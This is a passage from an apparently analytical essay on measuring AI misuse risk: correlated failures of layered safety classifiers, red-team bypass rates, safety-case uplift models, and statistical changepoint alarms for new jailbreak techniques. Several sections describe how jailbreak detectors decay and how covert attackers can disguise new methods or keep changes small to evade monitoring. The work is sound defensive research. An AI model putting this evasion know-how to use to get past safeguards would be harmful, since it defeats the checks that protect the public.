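Cutting each layer's failure rate tenfold reduces joint failures a hundredfold if the layers are independent, but only about elevenfold if β is 10%. Adding a third layer with the same blind spot to the original two would lower the joint failure rate only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999.

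Engineers have rough values for β. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and more if the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate β by grading a system on a checklist of eight design features and adding up the points. In the version that *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies to digital control systems in nuclear plants, β ranges from 0.1% for the best grades to 30% for the worst.

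A developer shouldn't simply borrow these values, because β is probably higher for AI safeguards than for pumps. Attackers, unlike floods, look for techniques that beat every layer, and they share the ones they find.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about techniques for getting AI systems to behave as intended. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. With a β of 10%, the figure would be about 1 in 100. After comparing seven techniques, they tentatively conclude that many ways of failing are common to several of them. They recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails differently from the others over a more reliable one that doesn't. The same reasoning applies to misuse.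 If the second classifier let through 5% of attacks but shared no weaknesses with the first, 1 attack in 2,000 would get past both, less than half as many as with the better but similar classifier.

Layers can also fail together even when no single flaw defeats both. Suppose a tenth of attacks use a new technique, and each layer lets through 9.1% of those attacks and 0.1% of the rest. Each layer then lets through 1% of attacks overall. Even if the layers fail independently for any given technique, about 1 attack in 1,200 gets past both. A hierarchical model accounts for this kind of dependence by estimating a separate rate for each attack class, but it does not account for blind spots within a class.

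### Why joint failures are so hard to measure

Engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). Red-team tests have the same problem. In 300 attempts, each of the two classifiers would fail about three times. The expected number of joint failures would be 0.03 if the layers were independent and 0.32 if β were 10%. The team would most likely see no joint failures in either case, and that result would lower the odds of the common cause by only a quarter.

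Testing one layer with attacks that have already beaten the other is far more informative. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that once a component has failed for an unknown reason, the chance that a common cause has also disabled its twin equals the common-cause share, here β. If β is 10%, an attack that has beaten the input classifier therefore has about an 11% chance of beating the output classifier, compared with 1% if the layers are independent. If 30 such attacks all fail against the second layer, the odds of the common cause fall by a factor of 23.

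The developer may already have these 30 attacks from earlier tests of the first layer. But many systems don't produce the data needed to measure β, because once the input classifier blocks a request, the output classifier has no answer to check. The developer therefore has to run test attacks with one layer switched off at a time and record which layers would have stopped each one.

Even then the estimate will be rough. If 2 of the 30 attacks get past the second layer, a flat prior gives a 95% interval of 2% to 21% for that layer's bypass rate. If the first layer lets through exactly 1% of attacks, the 95% interval for the combined bypass rate is 1 in 4,900 to 1 in 470.

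### From red-team hours to risk

A bypass rate doesn't measure how much harm will follow. Clymer and colleagues try to connect the two in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

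The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one path to the harm. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

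The developer tests bans separately, because constantly banning red-teamers would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If someone spent 40 hours on ten requests and would have been banned five times, and each new account takes 12 hours, the total is 100 hours. This design accounts for an important common cause of failure in the classifiers and bans. Bans depend on the classifiers' flags, so an attack that the classifiers miss doesn't trigger a ban, and the main test correctly adds no penalty.

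The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected annual harm is

R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times t that people invest)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The developer calculates R with and without the AI assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's formula for the case without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

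Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice would make Q requests a day with an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they also take the evasion time E(r) from the red-team test. So

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice gets just as far but takes longer. In the invented example below, evading the safeguards doubles the time needed, so a novice who spends four months gets as far as they would in two months with the unprotected model.

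| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | With unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 8 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year, from 20 attempts | | 0.027 | 0.220 | 0.059 |

The unprotected model adds 0.193 successes a year, compared with 0.032 for the safeguarded one. The safeguards only double the time needed, but they remove about five sixths of the added risk because few people are willing to spend the extra time.

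Most of the numbers in such a model are judgements.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time to evade safeguards, E(r) | Red-team test, plus extrapolation and some judgement about illegal ways around bans |
| Success with the unprotected model, and requests per day | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
| Success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Time people are willing to invest | Expert judgement |
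| Attempts per year and damage per success | Expert judgement |

The estimated risk is proportional to the number of attempts, a, and the damage, D. If experts underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the risk estimate will be ten times too low, no matter how carefully the red team works. Experts also disagree most about these inputs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts differed far more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance that a step succeeds.

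Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects success only through time, that the number of attempts is fixed and that attempts are independent. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that all can be made conservative. Independence seems the most doubtful assumption, since one published universal jailbreak would help every attacker at once.

To deal with that danger, the developer promises to keep testing after release and to bring the risk back down within a month if it is heading above a threshold. The red team searches for new jailbreaks online and can buy them on black markets. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need months to complete an attempt. A month is therefore fast enough in this example, though the simulation assumes that the jailbreak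 doesn't attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of harms that take only days or a few requests.

The three main claims of the finished safety case are that the assistant can't add much risk by any other path, that the risk on this path stays below the threshold if the developer follows its policies, and that the safeguards will remain in place. The evidence for several of the supporting claims is just "expert assessment". I would trust the argument mainly for finding out which judgements matter, rather than for the number it produces.

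### Bayesian networks

A developer also has evidence that doesn't fit into one formula, such as threat reports, benchmark scores and expert opinions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining this evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect others. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, Bayes' rule updates all the others.

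A network with three nodes can represent the new attack technique from the earlier example: whether an attack uses the technique, whether the input classifier fails, and whether the output classifier fails. Arrows lead from the first node to the other two, so the developer can use one classifier's failure to infer its cause and then predict whether the other will fail. Before any observation, there is a 10% chance that an attack uses the technique and a 1% chance that it beats the output classifier. If the developer learns that an attack has beaten the input classifier, the chance that it used the technique rises to 91%, and its chance of beating the output classifier rises to 8.3%.

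The developer can also estimate the effect of a change. If a patch or a police raid reduced the new technique's share of attacks from 10% to 2%, the share of attacks that get past both layers would fall from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 6,000. Changing each input in turn shows which affects the risk most. Jackson and colleagues argue that this approach is better than the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, which mostly treat a capability as either present or absent and often rely on vague terms such as "meaningful" assistance.

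Their own network, which covers phishing emails, is only an illustration. They note that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs. Some of the available data are also biased, since security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. A network also needs regular maintenance, including changes to its structure, because updating the probabilities can't add a missing arrow. If the network has no node for the new technique, it will treat the two classifiers as independent however much evidence it receives.

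*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts numbers on nine such networks, each for a different kind of cyberattack. But it assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, so the networks don't measure how much safeguards help. It also advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A developer could account for safeguards by adding a node for the evasion time from a red-team test between the model's capabilities and the attacker's success.

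### When to act

Suppose that P is the posterior probability that the risk exceeds a threshold, L is the loss if it does and the developer does nothing, and C is the cost of acting. If acting would prevent the whole loss, the developer should act when

P × L > C

or, equivalently, when P is greater than C/L. If acting would prevent only half of the loss, L should be halved. The common practice of requiring 95% confidence that the bypass rate is below a limit is a special case of this rule, in which the loss is 20 times the cost of acting.

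The rule can require action even when the best estimate is below the threshold. Suppose the developer's threshold is one bypass in 1,000 attacks (0.1%), and each of its two classifiers lets through 1% of attacks. The developer is 80% sure that the classifiers have little in common (β = 1%) but sees a 20% chance that they share a serious blind spot (β = 30%).

| | Probability | Combined bypass rate |
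|---|---|---|
| Little in common | 80% | 0.020% |
| Shared blind spot | 20% | 0.305% |
| Mean | | 0.077% |

The mean is below the threshold, which alone would favor release, but there is a 20% chance that the rate is three times the threshold. If the loss in that case would be $50 million, and delaying the release to retrain one classifier would cost $5 million, the developer should delay, because the expected loss from releasing the model now is $10 million.

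The posterior mean is enough if harm grows in proportion to the bypass rate, as it roughly does for spam. The probability of exceeding a threshold matters when harm jumps at some point, for example when a bypass becomes reliable enough for attackers to build a business on it. If harm grows in some other way, the developer can average the loss over the whole posterior.

The hardest question is whose losses to count. The developer pays for the delay, but other people suffer most of the harm. If the developer counted only $10 million of the $50 million as its own, the expected loss would be $2 million and it would release the model. L should include the harm to everyone. Jackson and colleagues make a related point when they call the definition of intolerable risk a societal question rather than a statistical one.

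Many developers instead handle uncertainty by choosing a cautious value for every input. Clymer and colleagues do this too, but warn that too much of it would mean "crying wolf". The caution compounds across inputs. If a risk is the product of four independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs, setting each at its 90th percentile puts the result at the 99.5th, a level of caution that nobody chose and few readers would notice. It is better to use input distributions that reflect the actual uncertainty and express the caution through L, where others can see and debate it.

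### Which test to run next

The developer in the example could also test before deciding. Information is valuable only if it could change a decision, and its expected value is how much it would reduce the expected loss.

If the developer knew for certain whether the classifiers share a blind spot, it would pay the $5 million only in the 20% of cases where they do. Its expected cost would fall from $5 million to $1 million, so perfect information is worth $4 million. Taking 30 attacks that beat the first classifier and trying them on the second would be nearly as informative. About 2% of them should get through if the classifiers have little in common, and about 30% if they share the blind spot. The best policy is to delay if four or more get through. This reduces the expected cost to about $1.1 million, so the test is worth about $3.9 million, and running it would probably cost a tiny fraction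 of that.

The same method can show which attack class to test next. The table below starts from the pooled estimates for five attack classes in the earlier example, where the common distribution had a mean of 3% and a strength of 50 attempts. Suppose a stricter filter for any one class would cost the developer $1 million, mostly from blocking harmless requests, and leaving a class unfiltered would cost $5 million if its bypass rate were above 5%. The developer should then add the filter if the chance that the rate is above 5% is more than one in five.

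| Attack class | Estimated bypass rate | Chance that it is above 5% | Best decision now | Value of 40 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 2.2% | 0.8% | No filter | Under $1,000 |
| Translation | 1.25% | 0.1% | No filter | Under $1,000 |
| Long conversations | 6.8% | 76% | Filter | $0 |
| Encodings | 1.7% | 3% | No filter | $15,000 |
| Images | 2.7% | 14% | No filter | $230,000 |

The last column is the average savings from making the best decision after each possible result, from 0 to 40 bypasses, weighted by the probability of that result. For images, there is a 28% chance of two or more bypasses. That would raise the chance of a rate above 5% to over one in five, and the developer would add the filter.

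The developer should add the filter now and spend the testing time on images. Most red teams would probably want to attack long conversations again, since these have the highest estimated bypass rate, but 40 more attempts there would not change the decision. Even if all of them failed, there would still be a 46% chance that the bypass rate is above 5%, and the developer would still add the filter.

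*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that evaluators look for the new benchmarks that would most reduce uncertainty about risk. That is a reasonable start, but it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong test. The estimate for long conversations is slightly more uncertain than the one for images (a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points compared with 2.2), yet only testing with images could change what the developer does.

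## Detecting that attackers have changed

Most of the estimates so far assume the bypass rate stays constant while data are collected, but attackers can multiply it within days by adopting a new attack technique. A developer wants to detect such a change quickly. However, a few unlucky months can look just like a real change, so a detection method that reacts faster will usually also raise more false alarms.

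### A long clean record hides a change

Suppose a developer's monitoring finds no bypasses for 60 months, and attackers then adopt a method that produces two a month. (Few AI models stay in use for five years, but the arithmetic is the same for weeks or days.) The developer uses the gamma model for bypasses over time with a prior of a = 1 and b = 1, equivalent to observing one bypass in one month. After three months of the new method, the posterior has a = 7 and b = 64. Its mean is 0.11 bypasses a month, about one-eighteenth of the true rate, and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.04 to 0.20. The estimate would take 60 months at the new rate to reach one bypass a month, half the true rate.

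The model assumes a constant rate, so it gives a month from five years ago the same weight as last month. The arithmetic is right under that assumption, and if the rate really had been constant, 60 clean months would be good evidence that six bypasses in three months were a fluke.

### Discounting old data

The simplest repair is to shrink the old data by a constant factor δ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new period:

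aₜ = δ × aₜ₋₁ + xₜ

bₜ = δ × bₜ₋₁ + hₜ

Here xₜ is the number of bypasses in period t and hₜ is the exposure, which is 1 if every month counts equally. Setting δ = 1 gives the fixed-rate model. With δ = 0.9, data from a year ago count for 28% of their original weight. The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so the estimate uses the equivalent of about ten months of data at full weight.

*Sequential Bayesian Analysis of Multivariate Count Data* (2016) derives this recursion for several series of counts that share a changing environment. In *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016) used a version of it to track how visitors moved around the Fox News website in 30-second intervals. They note that an analyst can also lower δ temporarily when a change seems likely. An AI developer could do this in the month after a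 patch or a new release.

Discounting widens the interval. *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026) shows that each discounting step multiplies the variance by 1/δ, or about 1.11 for δ = 0.9, before the new data reduce it again. If bypasses really had come at a steady 0.5 a month for 60 months, the 95% interval would be about 0.35 to 0.70 with the full record and about 0.16 to 1.02 with discounting.

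Discounting can also make the estimated bypass rate far too low for safeguards that rarely fail. The recursion shrinks the prior along with the data, so after 60 months without a bypass, a is only 0.0018, while b has settled near 10. The estimate is then one bypass in more than 450 years, based on five years of data. A simple fix is to discount only the data and add the prior at full strength every time. The estimate after the same 60 months is then 0.09 bypasses a month, or about one a year.

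### Estimating when the last change happened

Discounting reduces the weight of old data at the same speed whether or not anything has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead estimates the time since the last changepoint, called the run length, r. The model estimates the current rate using only data from the current run. Because the run length is unknown, the model keeps a probability for every possible value.

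Each new count updates those probabilities in two ways. Either the run continues and becomes one period longer, or it ends and the next period starts a new one:

P(rₜ = r + 1, data to t) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, data to t − 1) × π(r) × (1 − H)

P(rₜ = 0, data to t) = sum over all r of P(rₜ₋₁ = r, data to t − 1) × π(r) × H

Here π(r) is the probability of the latest count given the data in a run of length r, and H, the hazard, is the chance that a run ends in any one period. Dividing each result by the total of the results turns them into probabilities.

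In the example, suppose changes come every 60 months on average, so H = 1/60. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the developer is certain that nothing changed during the clean months. When a = 1, the probability of x bypasses in the next month under the gamma model is b/(b + 1)ˣ⁺¹. For two bypasses, that is 0.00026 if the old run continues (b = 61) and 0.125 if a new run has just begun (b = 1), so the likelihood ratio is 488. The prior odds of a change are 1 to 59, which makes the posterior odds 8.3 to 1. Two bypasses in one month raise the probability of a change from 1.7% to 89%.

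| Months at the new rate of 2 | Fixed rate | Discounted, δ = 0.9 | Run-length model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.90 |

The run-length model gets close to the true rate within two months, but it depends on guesses about how often changes happen and what rates they lead to. If changes came every 600 months on average, the same two bypasses would give a 45% probability of a change instead of 89%. With the original hazard, a single bypass would give a 21% probability.

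Adams and MacKay tested the same gamma model on the dates of coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. Their method assumes that the rates before and after a change are independent, so a new run starts from the prior and ignores all earlier data. This assumption may suit a new mining law better than a new jailbreak, because attackers can often keep using old techniques alongside the new one.

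### Raising an alarm

A developer may want an alarm rather than a running estimate. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. The developer chooses a normal rate λ₀ and a worrying rate λ₁, and gives each month a score equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. For a month with x incidents, that is

Z = x × log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

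The running total W starts at zero, adds each month's score, and never falls below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The alarm sounds when W crosses a threshold. If the normal rate is 0.5 incidents a month and the worrying rate is 1.5, each incident adds 1.10 to W and each month subtracts 1. W is reset to zero whenever it would go negative, so that a long quiet period does not hide a later rise the way it did in the fixed-rate model.

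The Shiryaev–Roberts method uses the likelihood ratio itself, L = exp(Z):

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Lₜ

CUSUM uses only the starting month that makes a change look most probable, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible starting month. Shiryaev–Roberts is the limit of a Bayesian rule as the assumed chance of a change in any one month approaches zero. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, report that CUSUM detects changes sooner if they happen early in the monitoring, while Shiryaev–Roberts does better if they happen late. Both methods require λ₁ to be specified in advance, but later versions estimate it from the data.

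### How long detection takes

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how fast any such alarm can be. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the best achievable delay in the worst case is roughly

delay ≈ log γ / I

where I is the average score per period after the change, a measure of how much information each period provides. CUSUM achieves this delay. For incident counts,

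I = λ₁ × log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

If incidents rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a month, I is 1.5 × 1.099 − 1 = 0.648. If the developer accepts one false alarm every 60 months, log γ is 4.09 and the detection delay is 4.09/0.648, or about 6.3 months. Nine or ten incidents would happen in that time, about six more than at the old rate.

Reducing false alarms to one in 600 months would add only 3.6 months to the delay. The delay grows much more when incidents are rare. If both incident rates were ten times lower, each month would provide a tenth of the information and the delay would be 63 months. An incident count is therefore a poor alarm for the most serious harms, and developers need to monitor something more frequent, such as blocked attempts or bypasses on less dangerous topics.

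The formula is an asymptotic approximation, so it may be inaccurate for one false alarm in 60 months. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) points out that Lorden's result concerns the limit as the time between false alarms goes to infinity. A slightly simplified CUSUM shows how far off the formula can be. Each month, its score changes by the number of incidents minus one, but never falls below zero. An alarm at a score of 2 gives one false alarm in 46 months and detects the rise to 1.5 after 3.8 months on average, even if the score is at zero when the change comes. An alarm at 3 gives one false alarm in 174 months and takes 5.7 months to detect the rise. With one false alarm in 60 months, the delay would thus be a little over four months, rather than the 6.3 months the formula gives.

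The alarm at 3 also shows how the delay depends on the size of the rise.

| New rate (old rate 0.5) | Average delay in months | Extra incidents before the alarm | Delay by Lorden's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37 | 9.2 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 7.4 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

All these delays depend on the developer hearing of each incident in the month it happens, and on incidents being independent. Late reports would lengthen the delays. Clusters of reports would cause more false alarms, since one published jailbreak can lead to a dozen reports in a week. Counting each technique at most once a month, however many people report it, would reduce these false alarms.

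### A detector that never learned about new jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model on the first month's prompts to recognize jailbreaks, then tested it on the following nine months. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

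Weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole test period from about 4% with a fixed detector to 0.3%. It needed no new labels from people. Each week, the current version of the detector labelled the new prompts, and the next version was trained on those labels. This works only if the attacks change slowly and the first version is good. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by one that was never retrained.

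The retrained detector also did poorly on two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. A second system, which the researchers call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It looks for prompts that have drawn a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the same wording gets harmful answers to those too. It can therefore recognize a jailbreak by its effect, even when the wording is unfamiliar. Active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset.

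The dataset is old and partly synthetic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring either the most popular templates, as novices might, or those gaining votes fastest, as experienced users might. The study covers only single messages written by people, and it assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it. It is good evidence that a fixed detector gets worse over time, but the decline could be much faster than 5.5% in nine months if attackers test their prompts against the detector.

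The developer may also overlook this decay, because counting attacks with the same detector will make them seem to become rarer. A separately labelled sample would reveal the problem quickly. If the miss rate had jumped from 0.2% to 5.5% at once, Lorden's formula implies that about 70 labelled jailbreaks would be enough to detect the change, with one false alarm per 10,000. However, it is hard to find 70 recent jailbreaks without relying on the detector.

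### Detecting attacks from an unknown source

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an alarm for new attack methods. It tests the hypothesis that the current prompts all come from one of the known sources, where a source is an attack method applied to a particular AI model. An ordinary change detector would sound whenever attackers switched between known methods, which happens all the time and may need no response.

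The detector uses the model's internal representation of each prompt to measure how far the prompt is from what is typical of each known source. It then calculates a conformal p-value for each source, which is essentially the share of stored prompts from that source that are at least as unusual. A low p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source. A prompt from one known source will have low p-values for the others, so the detector raises an alarm only if the prompts fit even the best-matching known source poorly.

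The researchers compared two ways of adding up this evidence. The windowed version, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if the average against every known source stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. The cumulative version, SR-DKW, uses a Shiryaev–Roberts recursion to combine evidence from the whole history.

They tested both on four open-weight models and eleven attack methods, treating one method at a time as unknown. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts. Some streams used a single known source throughout, and the others switched source halfway.

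| | Windowed (Persist-3) | Cumulative (SR-DKW) |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an unknown source | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| 95% interval | 33.5%–62.7% | 49.0%–79.3% |
| False alarms in streams that switched between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| False alarms in streams with no switch | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |

Accumulating evidence helps because an unknown source may look only slightly odd at each prompt. When the researchers cut the cumulative version's memory to ten prompts, its detection rate fell from 64.8% to 37.7%. The windowed version's advantage is that the old source can no longer affect its decisions twelve prompts after a switch, whereas the cumulative version may carry old evidence forward indefinitely. This advantage should matter most if attackers switch often. In the main test, where each stream switched at most once, the cumulative version did at least as well on every measure.

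Even the better version missed more than a third of the unknown sources in 500 prompts. Detection depended almost entirely on how different the new source was from the nearest known one (a correlation of 0.98). Qian and colleagues also prove that if a new source produces the same pattern of p-values as a known one, no detector that relies on those p-values can tell them apart. An attacker could exploit this by disguising a new method as an old one, though the existing safeguards might then be more likely to block it.

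Adding the alarm to existing safeguards helped. On replayed attacks, one safeguard blocked 39.7% of the prompts that had originally succeeded. With the windowed alarm it blocked 47.1%, and with the cumulative one 49.7%. These figures are accurate only if sending a prompt for stricter review always prevents the harm. The test streams contained only attacks, in long stretches from one source at a time. A real developer would first have to separate attacks from millions of ordinary requests, and would see many attackers using different methods at once.

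### When attackers respond to the detector

Changepoint methods were designed for machines and mines, which don't react to being monitored. The simplest run-length model has a constant hazard, so a change is equally likely every month. But attackers look for a new method when a patch blocks the old one, so changes should cluster after patches. A developer can account for this by raising the hazard after each patch. In the earlier example, the probability of a change was 21% after one bypass followed 60 clean months. If the developer had just released a patch and thought there was a 25% chance that attackers would respond with a new method, the probability after the same bypass would be 84%.

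Attackers can also try to avoid detection by changing their behavior only slightly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an adversary who knows how often the detector may raise a false alarm and limits the size of the change accordingly. Lorden's formula assumes a change of fixed size, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. If the adversary makes the change smaller as γ grows, the delay can grow in proportion to γ. Making false alarms ten times rarer would then make detection ten times slower, leaving the alarm nearly useless.

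Attackers can sometimes cause more extra incidents before the alarm with a small increase in the rate than with a large one. In the table of delays, raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.75 causes 9.2 extra incidents before the alarm, compared with 5.2 for raising it to 3. The smaller increase takes three years to cause that many, though, and the developer may replace the model before then. The attackers would also have to control the total number of incidents. Most misuse probably comes from many people who don't coordinate, and one who holds back can't stop the others from setting off the alarm. The covert adversary is therefore a better model of a single well-organized group, such as a government's hackers, than of the users of a public jailbreak.

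Finally, attackers can move to places the developer doesn't monitor, such as another company's model or a language that reviewers don't read. Recorded incidents would then fall, and an alarm set to detect only rises would not go off. A developer should therefore monitor for falls as well. By Lorden's formula, a drop from 0.5 incidents a month to none would take about eight months to detect with one false alarm in 60 months. Better safeguards would produce the same drop, so the developer would still have to find out whether the attackers had moved elsewhere.

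### What else could have changed

An alarm shows only that the counts have probably changed. A rise from 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a month could come from better attackers, but also from a weaker safeguard, a more capable model, three times as many users or a new way to report incidents.

| What changed | What the developer might see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Unfamiliar methods in the logs | Try the new attacks on an old copy of the system |
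| Model | A rise that starts with a new release | Try old attacks on both models, with the same safeguards |
| Safeguard | A rise that starts with an update | Try old attacks on the same model, with both sets of safeguards |
| Traffic | More attempts, of which the same share succeed | Divide incidents by attempts or users |
| Reporting | More reports, including reports of old incidents | Sort incidents by the date they happened, and plant test bypasses to see how many monitoring catches |

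It's often hard to tell from dates alone whether the attackers or the system changed, because a company may release a new model and new safeguards on the same day, and the launch attracts jailbreakers. Keeping a working copy of the old system and a fixed set of old attacks helps distinguish the two. Suppose last year's attacks got past last year's system 1% of the time, and this month's attacks get past today's system 4% of the time. If last year's attacks also get past today's system 4% of the time, the system has become weaker. If last year's attacks get past today's system only 1% of the time, but this month's attacks get past the old system 4% of the time, the attackers have improved.

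This comparison can miss some improvement by attackers, because they design their methods for today's system and those methods may do worse against the old one. It can also miss the effect of a more capable model, which may make each bypass more harmful without making bypasses more common.

Changes in traffic are the easiest to handle. If the number of users triples, the developer can triple the exposure hₜ in the discounted model, or triple the λ₁ − λ₀ that CUSUM subtracts each month, so that the added traffic doesn't count as a change in attackers. Attempts are a better measure of exposure than users, if monitoring can count them reliably.

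The right response depends on the cause. If attackers have a new method, the developer should patch it and raise the reserve for unseen attack classes. If the developer has only opened a better reporting channel, it should restart CUSUM with a higher normal rate and revise the old estimates upwards, since the earlier record probably missed many incidents. Stricter filters in that case would block harmless users without addressing any new threat.

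## Whether updating from incidents lags behind new capabilities

While a developer is still working out whether last quarter's incidents were bad luck, attackers may already have moved to a better AI model or a new technique. If this happens regularly, a developer that revises its estimates only after incidents will always be describing the attackers of some months ago. The argument has four premises:

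1. Incidents are few.
2. Developers miss many of them and hear of others late.
3. Detecting a change takes a minimum amount of data.
4. The capabilities of attackers and models change within months.

If all four premises are true, the estimated bypass rate applies to past attackers rather than current ones. All four are plausible, but the first three hold only for some kinds of misuse and data, and the fourth is less closely connected to bypasses than it first appears.

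### How long the data take

Incidents involving the gravest harms, such as weapons development, are rare, but spam and fraud are common. If a developer normally records 50 fraud cases a month and the number triples, Lorden's formula for the shortest achievable detection delay gives about two days. The argument that updating lags behind new capabilities therefore matters mainly for rare and serious misuse.

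For a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a month, the same formula gives a delay of 6.3 months, with one false alarm every 60 months. This figure assumes the developer hears of every incident. If it detects only one in four, the recorded rate rises from 0.125 to 0.375 a month. Each month then provides a quarter as much information, and the delay becomes 4.09/0.162, or about 25 months.

Red-team tests can be much faster. Suppose a red team runs 200 trials a week and the bypass rate rises from 1% to 3%. Each trial then provides, on average,

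0.03 × log(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × log(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

units of information, so a week provides 2.63. With one false alarm in 260 weeks, which is also 60 months, the delay is log(260)/2.63, or about 2.1 weeks.

The next table compares these delays with two measures of AI progress: an index of general capability, which rises by 14 points a year, and the length of hacking task that AI models can complete, which doubles every 4.7 months.

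| Data | Change | Delay by Lorden's formula | Rise in capability index | Growth in hacking task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 0.5 to 1.5 a month | 6.3 months | 7 points | 2.5 times |
| One incident in four | 0.125 to 0.375 a month | 25 months | 29 points | 41 times |
| Blocked attempts | 20 to 30 a month | 1.9 months | 2 points | 1.3 times |
| Red-team trials, 200 a week | 1% to 3% | 2.1 weeks | 0.6 points | 1.1 times |

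The 25-month figure is much too high, because Lorden's formula is inaccurate when a developer records only seven or eight incidents between false alarms. A simple CUSUM, whose score rises by one for each recorded incident and falls by a quarter each month, would detect the change after about nine months at the same false-alarm rate. The comparable delay with every incident recorded was a little over four months, so missing three quarters of the incidents roughly doubles the delay rather than quadrupling it.

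If reports arrive three months late on average, the developer might need about a year, rather than nine months, to notice that serious incidents have tripled. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case promises to bring a rising risk back down within a month, which it could not do by counting incidents.

The two-week figure for the red team is also too optimistic, because it treats the 200 trials as independent. If they consist of 20 variants each of ten techniques, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a technique, they provide about as much information as 69 independent trials, and the delay grows to about six weeks. More importantly, the red team has to use the attackers' new methods. If it keeps testing last year's techniques, it will keep measuring a bypass rate of 1% however many trials it runs. The red team may learn of a new method only after somebody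 discovers an incident, in which case some of the delay in discovering incidents also affects its tests.

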